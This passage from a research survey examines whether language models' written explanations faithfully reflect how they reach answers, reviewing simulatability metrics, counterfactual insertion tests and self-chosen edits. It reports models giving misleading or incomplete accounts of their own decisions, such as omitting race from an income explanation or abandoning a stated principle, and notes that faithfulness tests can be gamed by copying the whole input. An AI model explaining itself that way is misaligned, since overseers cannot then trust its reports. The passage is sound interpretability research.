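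The intervals are 95% confidence intervals. The accuracies are for an observer given both the input and the explanation. In the human row, the observer predicts the label that the crowd worker was explaining.

MT-RA shows why the adjustment matters. Its explanations gave the observer the highest accuracy on both datasets, higher than human explanations did, but its LAS on CommonsenseQA was indistinguishable from zero. ST-RA had the highest LAS of the four on both datasets, and Hase and colleagues describe its scores as roughly human-level.

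These scores are not very stable. Retraining everything with two other random seeds gave MT-RA scores of 0.32 and 6.33 on CommonsenseQA and raised MT-RE's score on SNLI from −15.83 to about −5, though the ranking mostly held. The choice of observer made a bigger difference to the human benchmark. With RoBERTa-Large as the observer on SNLI, human explanations no longer helped, scoring −1.09 ± 2.69, and ST-RA scored 4.74 ± 9.68. "Human-level" on SNLI therefore means little more than matching a small score that depends on the observer model.

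### Why explanations that follow the answer score higher

The rationalizing designs did better than their reasoning counterparts on both datasets. MT-RE fell short because its explanations tended to mislead the observer when they didn't leak the answer, and ST-RE because its explanations tended to leak the answer on items where the observer could already guess it from the input.

An explainer that isn't given the model's answer can easily produce an explanation that supports a different one. Suppose a model answers "neutral" to the guitar item, but its explanation, generated separately from the same input, is "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep." The observer follows the explanation and wrongly predicts "contradiction". If the explainer had been given the label "neutral", it would probably have written something like "Just because a man is on stage doesn't mean he is awake", and the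 observer would have been right. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) found that explanations written without the answer lowered an observer's accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9% when the explainer had trained on CoS-E, and to 44.64% when it had trained on ECQA. As in the noise test, the observer was predicting gold labels, so wrong answers also lowered the score.

An explanation written with knowledge of the answer thus agrees with it, but that doesn't make the explanation faithful. Someone with no access to the model could write the line about the guitar from the two sentences and the word "contradiction", and its LAS would be the same whether or not the model had used the premise.

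A faithful explanation can also score zero. The observer has trained on thousands of the model's answers and may have learned that the model answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "sleeping". It can then predict the answer correctly from the input alone, so the explanation "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" doesn't improve its accuracy. LAS measures only what an explanation adds to this particular observer's accuracy, and a well-trained observer may have already learned more about the model's shortcuts than about its reasons.

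### BLEU scores and human ratings

Hase and colleagues found that BLEU, which measures word overlap with human explanations, didn't track LAS. On SNLI, the four designs had BLEU scores between 19.41 and 20.94, while their LAS ranged from −15.83 to 6.74. They point out that BLEU can give a higher score to an explanation that doesn't support the model's answer. If the gold label is A and the model answers B, an explanation that argues for A will usually resemble the human explanation more than one that argues for B.

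To check the T5 observer, three of the researchers predicted answers themselves for 600 items. Their item-level scores correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). Explanations helped T5 on 159 items and helped the researchers on 50 of those. On most of the rest, the explanations made no difference, often because the researchers could predict the answer from the input alone.

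Crowd workers also rated explanations from one to five for how well they told the reader why someone had picked an answer. LAS didn't correlate well with these ratings. In a regression on the observer's three kinds of prediction, the strongest predictor on both datasets was leakage, meaning whether the observer could tell the answer from the explanation alone. Leakage was associated with a rating 0.21 points higher on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 points higher on SNLI. In the simple averages, however, ratings on both datasets differed more by whether the observer was right with the input and explanation together than by leakage. Still, leaking explanations got higher ratings even though workers had been told to give low ratings to explanations that only repeat the answer.

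Hase and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to learn from human explanations because they pick up the leaked label and neglect the rest of the explanation. They also tried optimizing explanations directly for higher LAS, but the effects were mostly insignificant.

### FRAME

Any such score needs testing itself, and Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three axioms for doing so:

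1. The score should be highest for a reference explanation, which consists of the model's answer restated.
2. It should stay the same when someone rewords the reference without changing its meaning, and change when the meaning changes.
3. It should give the reference about the same score however good the model is at the task.

They tested four scores on T5 models for e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E. One uses the self-rationalizing model as its own observer. This hardly works, because the model already predicts its own answers perfectly from the input, so an explanation can only lower its accuracy. Restating the answer lowered it by 34 points on CoS-E v1.0. The other two existing types use separately trained observers. One has them predict gold labels, like the score of Wiegreffe and colleagues. The other has them predict the model's answers, and is close to the score of Hase and colleagues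 but without the leakage adjustment.

None of the three scores satisfied all the axioms. On e-SNLI, restating the answer raised the accuracy of the observer that predicted the model's answers by only 9.10 points, and this observer did just 1% better with the restated answer than with the other explanations. When Chan and colleagues changed the restated answer's meaning, the score based on gold labels moved by 40.53 points, but the score based on the model's answers moved by only 5.23. That score also broke the third axiom, because the benefit of restating the answer differed by 32.97 points between items the model got right and those it got wrong, even though the restated answer is equally informative either way.

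Chan and colleagues attribute this to pretraining. An observer that already knows the task can predict most correct answers, so explanations add little on those items. Their score instead uses observers that start from random parameters and learn only from the model's answers. With these observers, restating the answer gained 54.77 points on e-SNLI, and the difference between items the model answered correctly and incorrectly shrank to 1.85 points. This score did better overall on the first and third axioms, but the score based on gold labels did better on the second.

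The drawback of this improvement is that a high score partly reflects how little the observer knows. A gain of 54.77 points is possible only if the observer was right at most about 45% of the time without the explanation. Chan and colleagues showed the same effect, perhaps unintentionally, with five human observers. When the researchers shifted every letter of the text by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", to keep the observers from using what they knew, the gain from restating the answer rose from 51.60 to 71.60 points.

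The first axiom is odd because it makes "contradiction" the ideal explanation of the answer "contradiction", although this is pure leakage and gives no reason. A good test of faithfulness should fail this axiom. Chan and colleagues treat leakage as a separate matter, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure only whether an explanation agrees with its answer. They concede that restated labels reveal very little about the reasoning behind an answer, and that using a second model as the observer assumes that the two models reason in much the same way. They conclude that future work should move beyond scores of this kind.

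### Predicting answers to related questions

Much of the trouble comes from asking the observer to predict the same answer that the explanation is about. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead tests counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer can use the explanation to predict the model's answers on different inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. This is a stricter test because the explanation can't state the answer to a question the model hasn't yet seen, so it has to describe a rule that the model also applies to other inputs.

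The test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation seems to bear on.
3. Observers judge whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to each new question. They may use common knowledge to fill gaps but must stick to the explanation where it applies. The researchers discard questions to which it implies no answer.
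4. The model answers the remaining questions, and the researchers compare its answers with what the observers inferred.

Precision is the share of these questions on which the two match. If $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the inferred answer to question $x'$ and $o(x')$ the model's actual answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

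A second measure, generality, is higher when the remaining questions are more varied, because an explanation about all birds should cover more cases than one about eagles.

Chen and colleagues applied the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are general language models rather than models fine-tuned on e-SNLI or CoS-E. The two models also wrote the related questions. In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. This explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, and GPT-4 said the opposite.

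On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written after it. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012), although raters agreed somewhat with one another about plausibility (0.388). Chen and colleagues infer that training models to please human raters may not make explanations more precise.

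Precision alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since an observer might have predicted many of the same answers without it. A wrong prediction also doesn't necessarily mean the explanation was unfaithful, because the model could follow its stated method exactly and still give an answer the observer didn't expect. In an example Mayne and colleagues take from this work, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs.

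### Gains in current models

Mayne and colleagues addressed both problems in 2026 by measuring observers' predictions with and without the explanation, and by taking related inputs from real data. They built most of their 7,000 pairs by turning six tables of facts about people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, into short descriptions. The two descriptions in such a pair differ in at most two features. A seventh dataset contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Their test goes beyond inserting a single word and checking whether the explanation mentions it, because the observer has to work out how several features combine.

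The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These are again general models, so the results don't directly apply to a T5 model trained to imitate crowd workers. Five language models, four of them from the 18 tested, served as observers. Each received the original description, the model's answer and the new description, and predicted the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it.

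Explanations raised the observers' average accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since there is less to gain when the observer is already good, the researchers also report a normalized gain:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Observers predicted GPT-5.2's answers correctly 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, for a normalized gain of 34.7%. Across the models, the normalized gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It can't always reach 100%, because a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question is partly unpredictable. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers put the maximum at 77.8% and measured 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

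The normalized gain differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes diagnosis but only 6.0% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, meaning that observers predicted its choices considerably worse after reading its explanations. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use explanations to oversee a model's moral judgments.

In some cases, all five observers predicted the model's answer incorrectly after reading its explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. Such cases made up between about 6% and 15% of the total for the models they list, with the smallest models at the high end. One is the driving dilemma in which GPT-5.2 abandoned its stated principle, and Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The label is a little too strong because the count includes cases in which the observers would also have been wrong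 without the explanation.

In the income data, changing education or occupation made misleading explanations more common, but changing sex, race or age didn't. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as difficulty describing complicated judgments rather than an attempt to hide bias. Still, some individual omissions were worrying. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, though the prediction changed when these were varied.

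How much an explanation helps also depends on the observer. The three weaker observers gained between 10.9 and 11.9 points, while GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash gained about 5. Without explanations, the weaker observers often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. Qwen3-32B made this mistake 38.8% of the time without explanations and 20.4% with them. Part of the benefit may therefore come from correcting an observer's tendency to expect too many changes, which a plausible explanation could do just as well even if it were unfaithful.

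### Would another model's explanation do as well?

Mayne and colleagues tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one from a model from a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible explanation worked equally well, the swap should make no difference.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
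| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Observers predicted every model family's answers better from its own explanations than from other families' explanations, and the differences are statistically significant. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short tenure, while Sonnet's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. Five observers then predicted GPT-5.2's answer for a related description, in which the employee had a longer tenure and more education. All five were right when given GPT-5.2's own explanation and wrong when given Sonnet's.

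Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. In the same table, another model's explanation provides between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of the benefit may therefore have nothing to do with self-knowledge. Or models that learned from similar text may weigh age or chest pain in similar ways, so that one model's explanation describes another model fairly accurately. Swapping explanations doesn't show which of these is true, but either way only a small part of the benefit depends on the model having written the explanation itself.

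In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of privileged knowledge in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Both models learned about themselves and each other from the same data, and they predicted each model's behavior equally well. The result doesn't refute the swap experiment, because these are small models and they answered yes or no about proposed edits instead of writing explanations. But it suggests a model can learn to predict its own behavior from evidence equally available to an outsider.

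### People as observers

Most of these observers were language models, and people seem to benefit less. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) had both kinds of observer predict answers to altered yes/no questions. Explanations raised a weaker language model's accuracy by about 30 points on average and a stronger one's by about 15. The 28 human volunteers predicting GPT-4's answers were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 predictions out of 700.

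The volunteers did best when the new question depended on a reason the explanation had stated explicitly. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth caution that an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without faithfully describing how it decides.

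## Do the explanations name what changed the answer?

Researchers test whether an explanation names the cause of an answer by changing the input, seeing whether the answer changes, and reading the new explanation. They first used this test to find explanations that contradict each other, and later to check whether an explanation mentions the change to the input.

### Explanations that contradict each other

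In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for contradictory explanations from the 2018 e-SNLI model that uses attention and writes an explanation before choosing a label. One premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model output "entailment" and explained, "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it output "contradiction" and explained, "Snowboarding is not done outside."

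The search works as follows:

1. Train another network to run the explainer in reverse. It receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis that could have led to that explanation.
2. Take an explanation from the original model and write statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's stock phrase. For example, "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not all dog are animal".
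3. Have the reverse network write a new hypothesis for each of these statements.
4. Give the original model the old premise with the new hypothesis. If its explanation matches one of the contradictory statements word for word, count a contradiction.

The search produced 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations from 9,824 test items. In a sample of 100 pairs, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, so the researchers estimated a success rate of about 4.51%. They also searched by hand and found no contradictions in the first 50 test items, or among 20 explanations about women and 16 about snowboarding, so contradictions seem to be rare in ordinary use.

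The measured rate depends heavily on the search method. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) wrote contradictory statements in more ways, such as by adding "not" or replacing an adjective with its opposite. In the smaller WT5 model, they found contradictions for 12.88% of e-SNLI items, compared with 2.19% using the older search. On CoS-E, the figures were 0.95% and 0.32%. They also report that better explanations don't necessarily contradict each other less. Their evidence comes from CoS-E, where people rated WT5's explanations above CAGE's but WT5 had about twice as many contradictions. On e-SNLI, NILE had both higher ratings and fewer contradictions.

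When a model's explanations contradict each other, something is wrong, but the explanations may still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that is asked questions about a picture. It answers that there is an animal because there is a dog, and then that there is no husky because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog when processing one question but not the other. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in how the model reached one of its answers. Camburu's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, makes the same point.

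The snowboarding pair may be a case of this kind. That model's second network receives only the explanation, so "Snowboarding is not done outside" did lead to the answer "contradiction". It is harder to say the same of WT5, which gives its answer before its explanation. For one premise about a man on a dirt bike, it labeled one hypothesis an entailment because "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and a nearly identical one a contradiction because "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." We would expect this if WT5 writes whatever explanation fits its label, but it could also have failed to connect dirt bikes with motorbikes the second time and chosen its label on that basis.

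The absence of contradictions in a model's explanations is even weaker evidence that they name what changed the answer. A model that chooses the label "contradiction" whenever it sees "sleeping" can still write consistent explanations about guitars. Jang and colleagues reduced WT5's contradictions on e-SNLI from 12.88% to 11.45% by adding relevant facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. The added facts bring the explanations closer to common knowledge but don't tie them to how the model reached its answer.

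### Inserting words that change the answer

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations omit what changed the answer. The researchers insert a word or short phrase into the input. If this changes the answer, the explanation of the new answer should mention the inserted text.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model output "neutral". When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model correctly output "contradiction", but its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The explanation fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue".

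Atanasova and colleagues fine-tuned the four T5 designs from the work on leakage-adjusted simulatability on e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, where the model picks which of two sentences goes against common sense. For each item, they tried 16 insertions from a T5 model trained to find words that change the answer, and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. An item counts as a failure if any of these insertions changes the answer without appearing in the explanation.

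| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, explains without using its answer (MT-RE) | 34.63% | 51.06% | 48.20% |
| One model, explains its answer (MT-RA) | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% |
| Two models, explanation first (ST-RE) | 35.63% | 59.04% | 48.70% |
| Two models, one explanation for each possible answer (ST-RA) | 37.04% | 52.02% | 51.90% |

These are shares of all test items, including those whose answer never changed. Among items whose answer changed, the failure rate was 49% to 58% on e-SNLI, 74% to 84% on ComVE and 82% to 88% on CoS-E.

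Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. Each item had up to 32 chances to fail, and more attempts would probably find more failures. Comparing the designs is more useful, because they were all tested the same way. The researchers see no consistent ranking across their tests. But ST-RE, which explains before it answers, failed more often than MT-RA, the design closest to WT5, on all three datasets. Explaining first evidently didn't make these models more likely to mention what had changed their answers.

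The style of the training data may account for some of the failures. One CoS-E question asks what happens when spending money without paying someone back. Inserting "increasingly" before "spending" changed the model's answer from "debt" to "bankruptcy", but its explanation was "bankruptcy is the only option that is a result of spending money." Many CoS-E explanations have the form "X is the only option that…", which rarely leaves room for an adverb. In 10 of 12 comparisons, explanations omitted the inserted words more often when they were random than when they came from the trained T5 model. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that this is because the random words are rare in the datasets. If so, a model that imitates crowd workers is unlikely to write such a word even when it changed the answer.

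### Rebuilding the input from the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues' other test checks whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer. They build a new input from the explanation and see whether the model gives the same answer.

On ComVE, the researchers kept the senseless sentence and replaced the sensible one with the model's explanation. One item pairs "Giraffes have long necks" with "Monkeys have long necks." The model correctly rejected the second sentence and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." When it then had to choose between "Monkeys have short necks" and "Monkeys have long necks," it rejected its own explanation, giving the reason "Monkeys have long necks."

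The test on e-SNLI uses the stock phrasing of most explanations to build a new premise and hypothesis. For example, the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat" gives the premise "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat". The model had labeled the original pair neutral, but it labeled this new pair an entailment. The original hypothesis also said that the people were about to go into a work building. That may be why the model answered "neutral", in which case its explanation gave the wrong reason.

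Depending on the design, 22.7% to 40.3% of ComVE items and 7.7% to 9.7% of e-SNLI items failed. (The paper's text gives up to 14% for e-SNLI, which doesn't match its table.) The low e-SNLI figures are misleading because the researchers could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs, and roughly 17% to 24% of those failed. They couldn't apply the test to CoS-E because its explanations don't follow a regular enough pattern.

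The two tests give conflicting results about the designs. On ComVE, the two-model systems had more failures than the corresponding single models when words were inserted, but fewer when the input was rebuilt (22.7% and 28.5%, against 36.9% and 40.3%). Like a contradiction, a failure on a rebuilt input does not prove that the explanation was unfaithful. The model may have rejected the sentence about giraffes and monkeys for the reason it gave, but be unreliable about monkeys' necks.

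### Explanations that mention everything

Siegel and colleagues point out that a model can easily pass the insertion test by copying the whole input as its explanation. Every inserted word then appears, so the test finds no unfaithful explanations, but a reader can't tell which words affected the answer.

Models can mark more words than people do even without any special incentive. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, asked chat models to pick out the words behind their classifications of sentences from movie reviews. With no limit on length, the models returned about 80% of the words, compared with the roughly 30% that people had marked.

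The remedy is to count the insertions that change nothing as well. Suppose that a researcher makes 100 insertions, with these invented results:

| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 10 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 10 | 60 |

The original test uses only the top row. Since 20 of the 30 influential words are missing from the explanations, it reports 67% unfaithfulness. Phi-CCT, which *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* introduced in 2025, uses all four numbers. It is the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it:

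$$\phi = \frac{10 \times 60 - 20 \times 10}{\sqrt{30 \times 70 \times 20 \times 80}} = \frac{400}{1833} \approx 0.22$$

A score of 1 means that explanations mention a word exactly when it changes the answer, and a score of 0 means that there is no relationship. If the model mentioned a random half of the words, it would score about 0. If it copied the input, the top row would be 30 and 0, a perfect result on the original test. Phi-CCT would then be 0 divided by 0, because what the explanations mention would not vary. Cheah and colleagues, who later based a training signal on Phi-CCT, treat this undefined result as a score of zero.

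Phi-CCT simplifies the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024. Instead of asking whether the answer changed, CCT measures how far the insertion moved the model's probabilities. If $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ before the insertion and $P'(a)$ the probability after it, the shift is

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \lvert P'(a) - P(a) \rvert$$

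and CCT is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. One e-SNLI premise describes three people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are scrawny. When the researchers made the horses "joyous", Llama 2 70B's probability of "neutral" fell from 75.0% to 4.9%, and its probability of "contradiction" rose from 23.6% to 94.4%. The shift was 0.70. The model explained that the horses "are joyous, so they are not scrawny". This is bad reasoning, but it mentions the word that changed the answer.

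Siegel and colleagues wanted to use probabilities because a yes-or-no measure counts a move from 49% to 51% as a change but ignores one from 1% to 49%. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* found that such cases are fairly rare. Across the paper's settings, Phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variance in CCT, compared with 9% for the original test. Phi-CCT is also easier to use because it doesn't need models' probabilities, which some companies don't release. Parcalabescu and Frank's criticism applies to both versions, since they regard tests of this kind as measures of self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

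Counting the harmless insertions changes the results considerably. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B without fine-tuning, giving it 20 examples with human explanations in each prompt.

| Dataset | Order | Influential words not mentioned | CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Answer first | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| e-SNLI | Explanation first | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA | Answer first | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ECQA | Explanation first | 28.8% | 0.038 |
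| ComVE | Answer first | 70.0% | 0.172 |
| ComVE | Explanation first | 69.2% | 0.238 |

The ECQA explanations look the most faithful on the original test but are the least faithful on CCT, because they tend to repeat large parts of the question and so mention most inserted words whether or not those words mattered. Explaining before answering improved the correlation only on ComVE.

### Explanation length and model size

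Correlations also depend on how often insertions change the answer, a weakness that *Verbosity Tradeoffs* works out in detail. In the invented case, the explanations mention a third of the influential words and a seventh of the harmless ones, 30% of insertions change the answer, and Phi-CCT is 0.22. If the mention rates stayed the same but only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, Phi-CCT would fall to 0.06, although the explanations would separate the two kinds of word just as well.

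When changes are this rare, Phi-CCT penalizes a model more for mentioning words that didn't change the answer than for leaving out words that did, so shorter explanations score higher. Qwen 2.5 72B scored as more faithful when the researchers asked it to be concise than when they asked it to be comprehensive.

To avoid this, *Verbosity Tradeoffs* proposes F-AUROC. The researchers prompt a model for explanations of several lengths. At each length, they record the share of influential words and the share of harmless words that the explanations mention. They plot the first share against the second and measure the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that mentions give no information about which words are influential, and 1 means that they identify those words perfectly. With only one point from the invented case, the area is $(1 + \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{7})/2 \approx 0.60$, regardless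 of how many insertions change the answer.

The study covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and uses 20,000 insertions on each of e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family. All the measures rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed it most closely. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models had a better tradeoff between the two mention rates, so the improvement wasn't just a change in explanation length.

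Imitating human explanations, by contrast, mainly changed the length of the models' explanations. Human explanations in e-SNLI and ComVE are shorter than chat models' default explanations, and models that imitated them mentioned fewer words that influenced the answer and fewer that didn't. Human explanations in ECQA are longer, and models that imitated them mentioned more of both. Imitators often differed from chat models of the same size because they struck a different balance between mentioning influential words and leaving out the others.

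### Is a missing word always an omission?

These tests look for the inserted word or a form of it, so they could miss an explanation that uses a synonym. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases of the inserted words, so this was not a problem for their small T5 models, but larger models may vary their wording more. Word matching can also overstate faithfulness, because an explanation that calls the inserted word irrelevant still counts as mentioning it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs* tried having language models judge mentions instead, but its early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

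Random insertions can also produce very strange sentences, such as one about a "semi-formal drummer". Siegel and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model rate the altered sentences and kept the most sensible 20%. The 2025 study kept only the top 5%, because it found that many sentences in the top 20% were still highly unnatural. Cheah and colleagues generate several candidates for each prompt and keep the best one. A strange word that changes the answer is still a cause, but a model's failure to report the effect of "semi-formal" may be weak evidence about its explanations of ordinary inputs.

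A more serious problem is that many insertions change the meaning, so the answer should change. In one example from *Verbosity Tradeoffs*, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she wants them to enjoy the field trip. Adding "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", and its explanation mentioned the word. A person might well have given the same answer for the same reason. In another example, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" changed the same model's answer from 99.8% "neutral" to 93.8% "entailment". Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, with no mention of the color.

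A supervisor worried about hidden influences needs to know about cases like the greyish building, where no sensible reader would expect the inserted word to matter. The published scores combine these with cases like "exultantly", where a plausible explanation will naturally include the word. A model could get a positive correlation by mentioning words that a person would find relevant, while never disclosing an influence that a person would find odd. Larger models may also score higher either because they are better at identifying what affects their answers or because they answer for more sensible reasons, which a plausible explanation is more likely to include.

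An explanation that omits an inserted word may still be partly right, because the word may have directed the model's attention to another part of the input that the explanation does name. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare but didn't test it. Phi-CCT can also wrongly penalize an explanation for mentioning a word when the input contains more than one reason for the same answer. Suppose someone changes the guitar premise to "A wide-awake man is playing the guitar on stage." The answer is still "contradiction", so "wide-awake" counts as having no effect on the answer. If the model explains that a wide-awake man can't be sleeping, Phi-CCT counts the mention against it, although the model may have relied on that word.

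### Edits that the model chooses itself

Another approach is to ask the model what change to the input would alter its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question and then edit the input as little as possible so that its answer would change. They then give it the edited input as a new question, and the edit passes if the answer changes. In the paper's illustration, the model changes a movie's description from "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable", and its verdict changes from negative to positive.

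The study tested ten chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on movie reviews and on a yes-or-no version of e-SNLI. None had been fine-tuned to imitate the e-SNLI explanations. The study also measured what share of each model's edits were to words that people had highlighted as evidence for the right answer.

| Models on e-SNLI | Edits that changed the answer | Edits on words people had highlighted |
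|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 70B | 19.8% to 88.5% | 25.7% to 50.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B to 72B | 51.4% to 93.6% | 34.1% to 49.8% |

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that faithful self-explanations are also closer to human ones. If so, the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations may matter less for capable models than it did for T5, because capable models' human-sounding explanations would more often be faithful.

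But the figures are averages for whole models. Larger models did better on both measures, but the individual edits that passed weren't necessarily the more human-like ones. In some runs, the researchers asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. For Qwen 2.5 32B on movie reviews, this raised the share of edits on human-highlighted words from 42.5% to 60.2%. It also made the edits less accurate as predictions of the model's behavior, since the share that changed the answer fell from 92.0% to 82.4%.

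An edit can also change the answer just by being large. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used tables with few enough possible inputs to check a model's answer to every one. The researchers asked o3, an OpenAI model, to change a house's details so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, and 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset. This changed the answer but didn't show how big the house had to be. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient edit on a task about incomes, the average share of edits that worked fell from 97% to 36% across seven models. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, and most of the original text usually survived, but with free text nobody can check whether any smaller edit would have been enough.

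Brandl and Eberle compared the words that people had highlighted with those the models named and those an attribution method picked out. Masking any of the three sets lowered the probability of the model's answer by a similar amount, so the human highlights looked about as faithful as the models' own explanations, even though the people who made them knew nothing about the models. But the attribution method's words barely overlapped with the human ones. If masking such different words has about the same effect, the test may be too imprecise to show which words a model relied on.

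The e-SNLI result of Kalyvas and colleagues is evidence against the crudest shortcut, answering from the hypothesis alone. Their models could edit only the premise, so a model using that shortcut could never have changed its own answer. The large models changed theirs about nine times in ten. But the model chooses the edit, and editing the evidence that people highlight should change any competent model's answer. The test doesn't check for influences that the model leaves unedited. The version of Qwen 2.5 72B that changed its own answer on 93.6% of e-SNLI items also changed its answer about the man sweeping the ground because of a greyish building.

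## Does training on written explanations change how a model answers?

A model's human-sounding explanations would be faithful if training had also taught it to decide the way people do. The loss doesn't require this, but learning to write explanations might still cause it. For example, learning to write "Nobody can play the guitar while asleep" might lead a model to compare a sentence about someone playing the guitar with one about that person sleeping, and then use the comparison in its answer. To find out whether this happens, researchers compare models trained with and without explanations.

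### Items where shortcuts fail

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, two each from the BART, T5 and GPT-2 families. They trained one version of each model only to answer, and another to answer and then explain, using explanations from e-SNLI for inference problems and from ECQA for commonsense questions. If learning to explain makes a model rely less on shortcuts, the version that explains should do better on items where the shortcuts lead to a wrong answer.

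To find such items, Ross and colleagues looked for features that occur with one label in the training data more often than chance would explain. In SNLI, "sleeping" was one of the strongest signs of contradiction, and high word overlap between the two sentences was the strongest sign of entailment. They found 3,496 of these features in SNLI but only 43 in the commonsense questions. An item is hard if its features suggest a wrong label, as "sleeping" does when the premise is "A man lies in bed, snoring" and the gold label is entailment.

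The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on 333 hard inference problems when a model also learns to explain. A dash means no clear difference.

| Model | 1,000 training items | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |
| BART-large | +2.0 | – | – |
| T5-base | – | −2.0 | −2.6 |
| T5-large | – | – | – |
| GPT-2 medium | +3.6 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| GPT-2 large | +3.6 | – | −2.0 |

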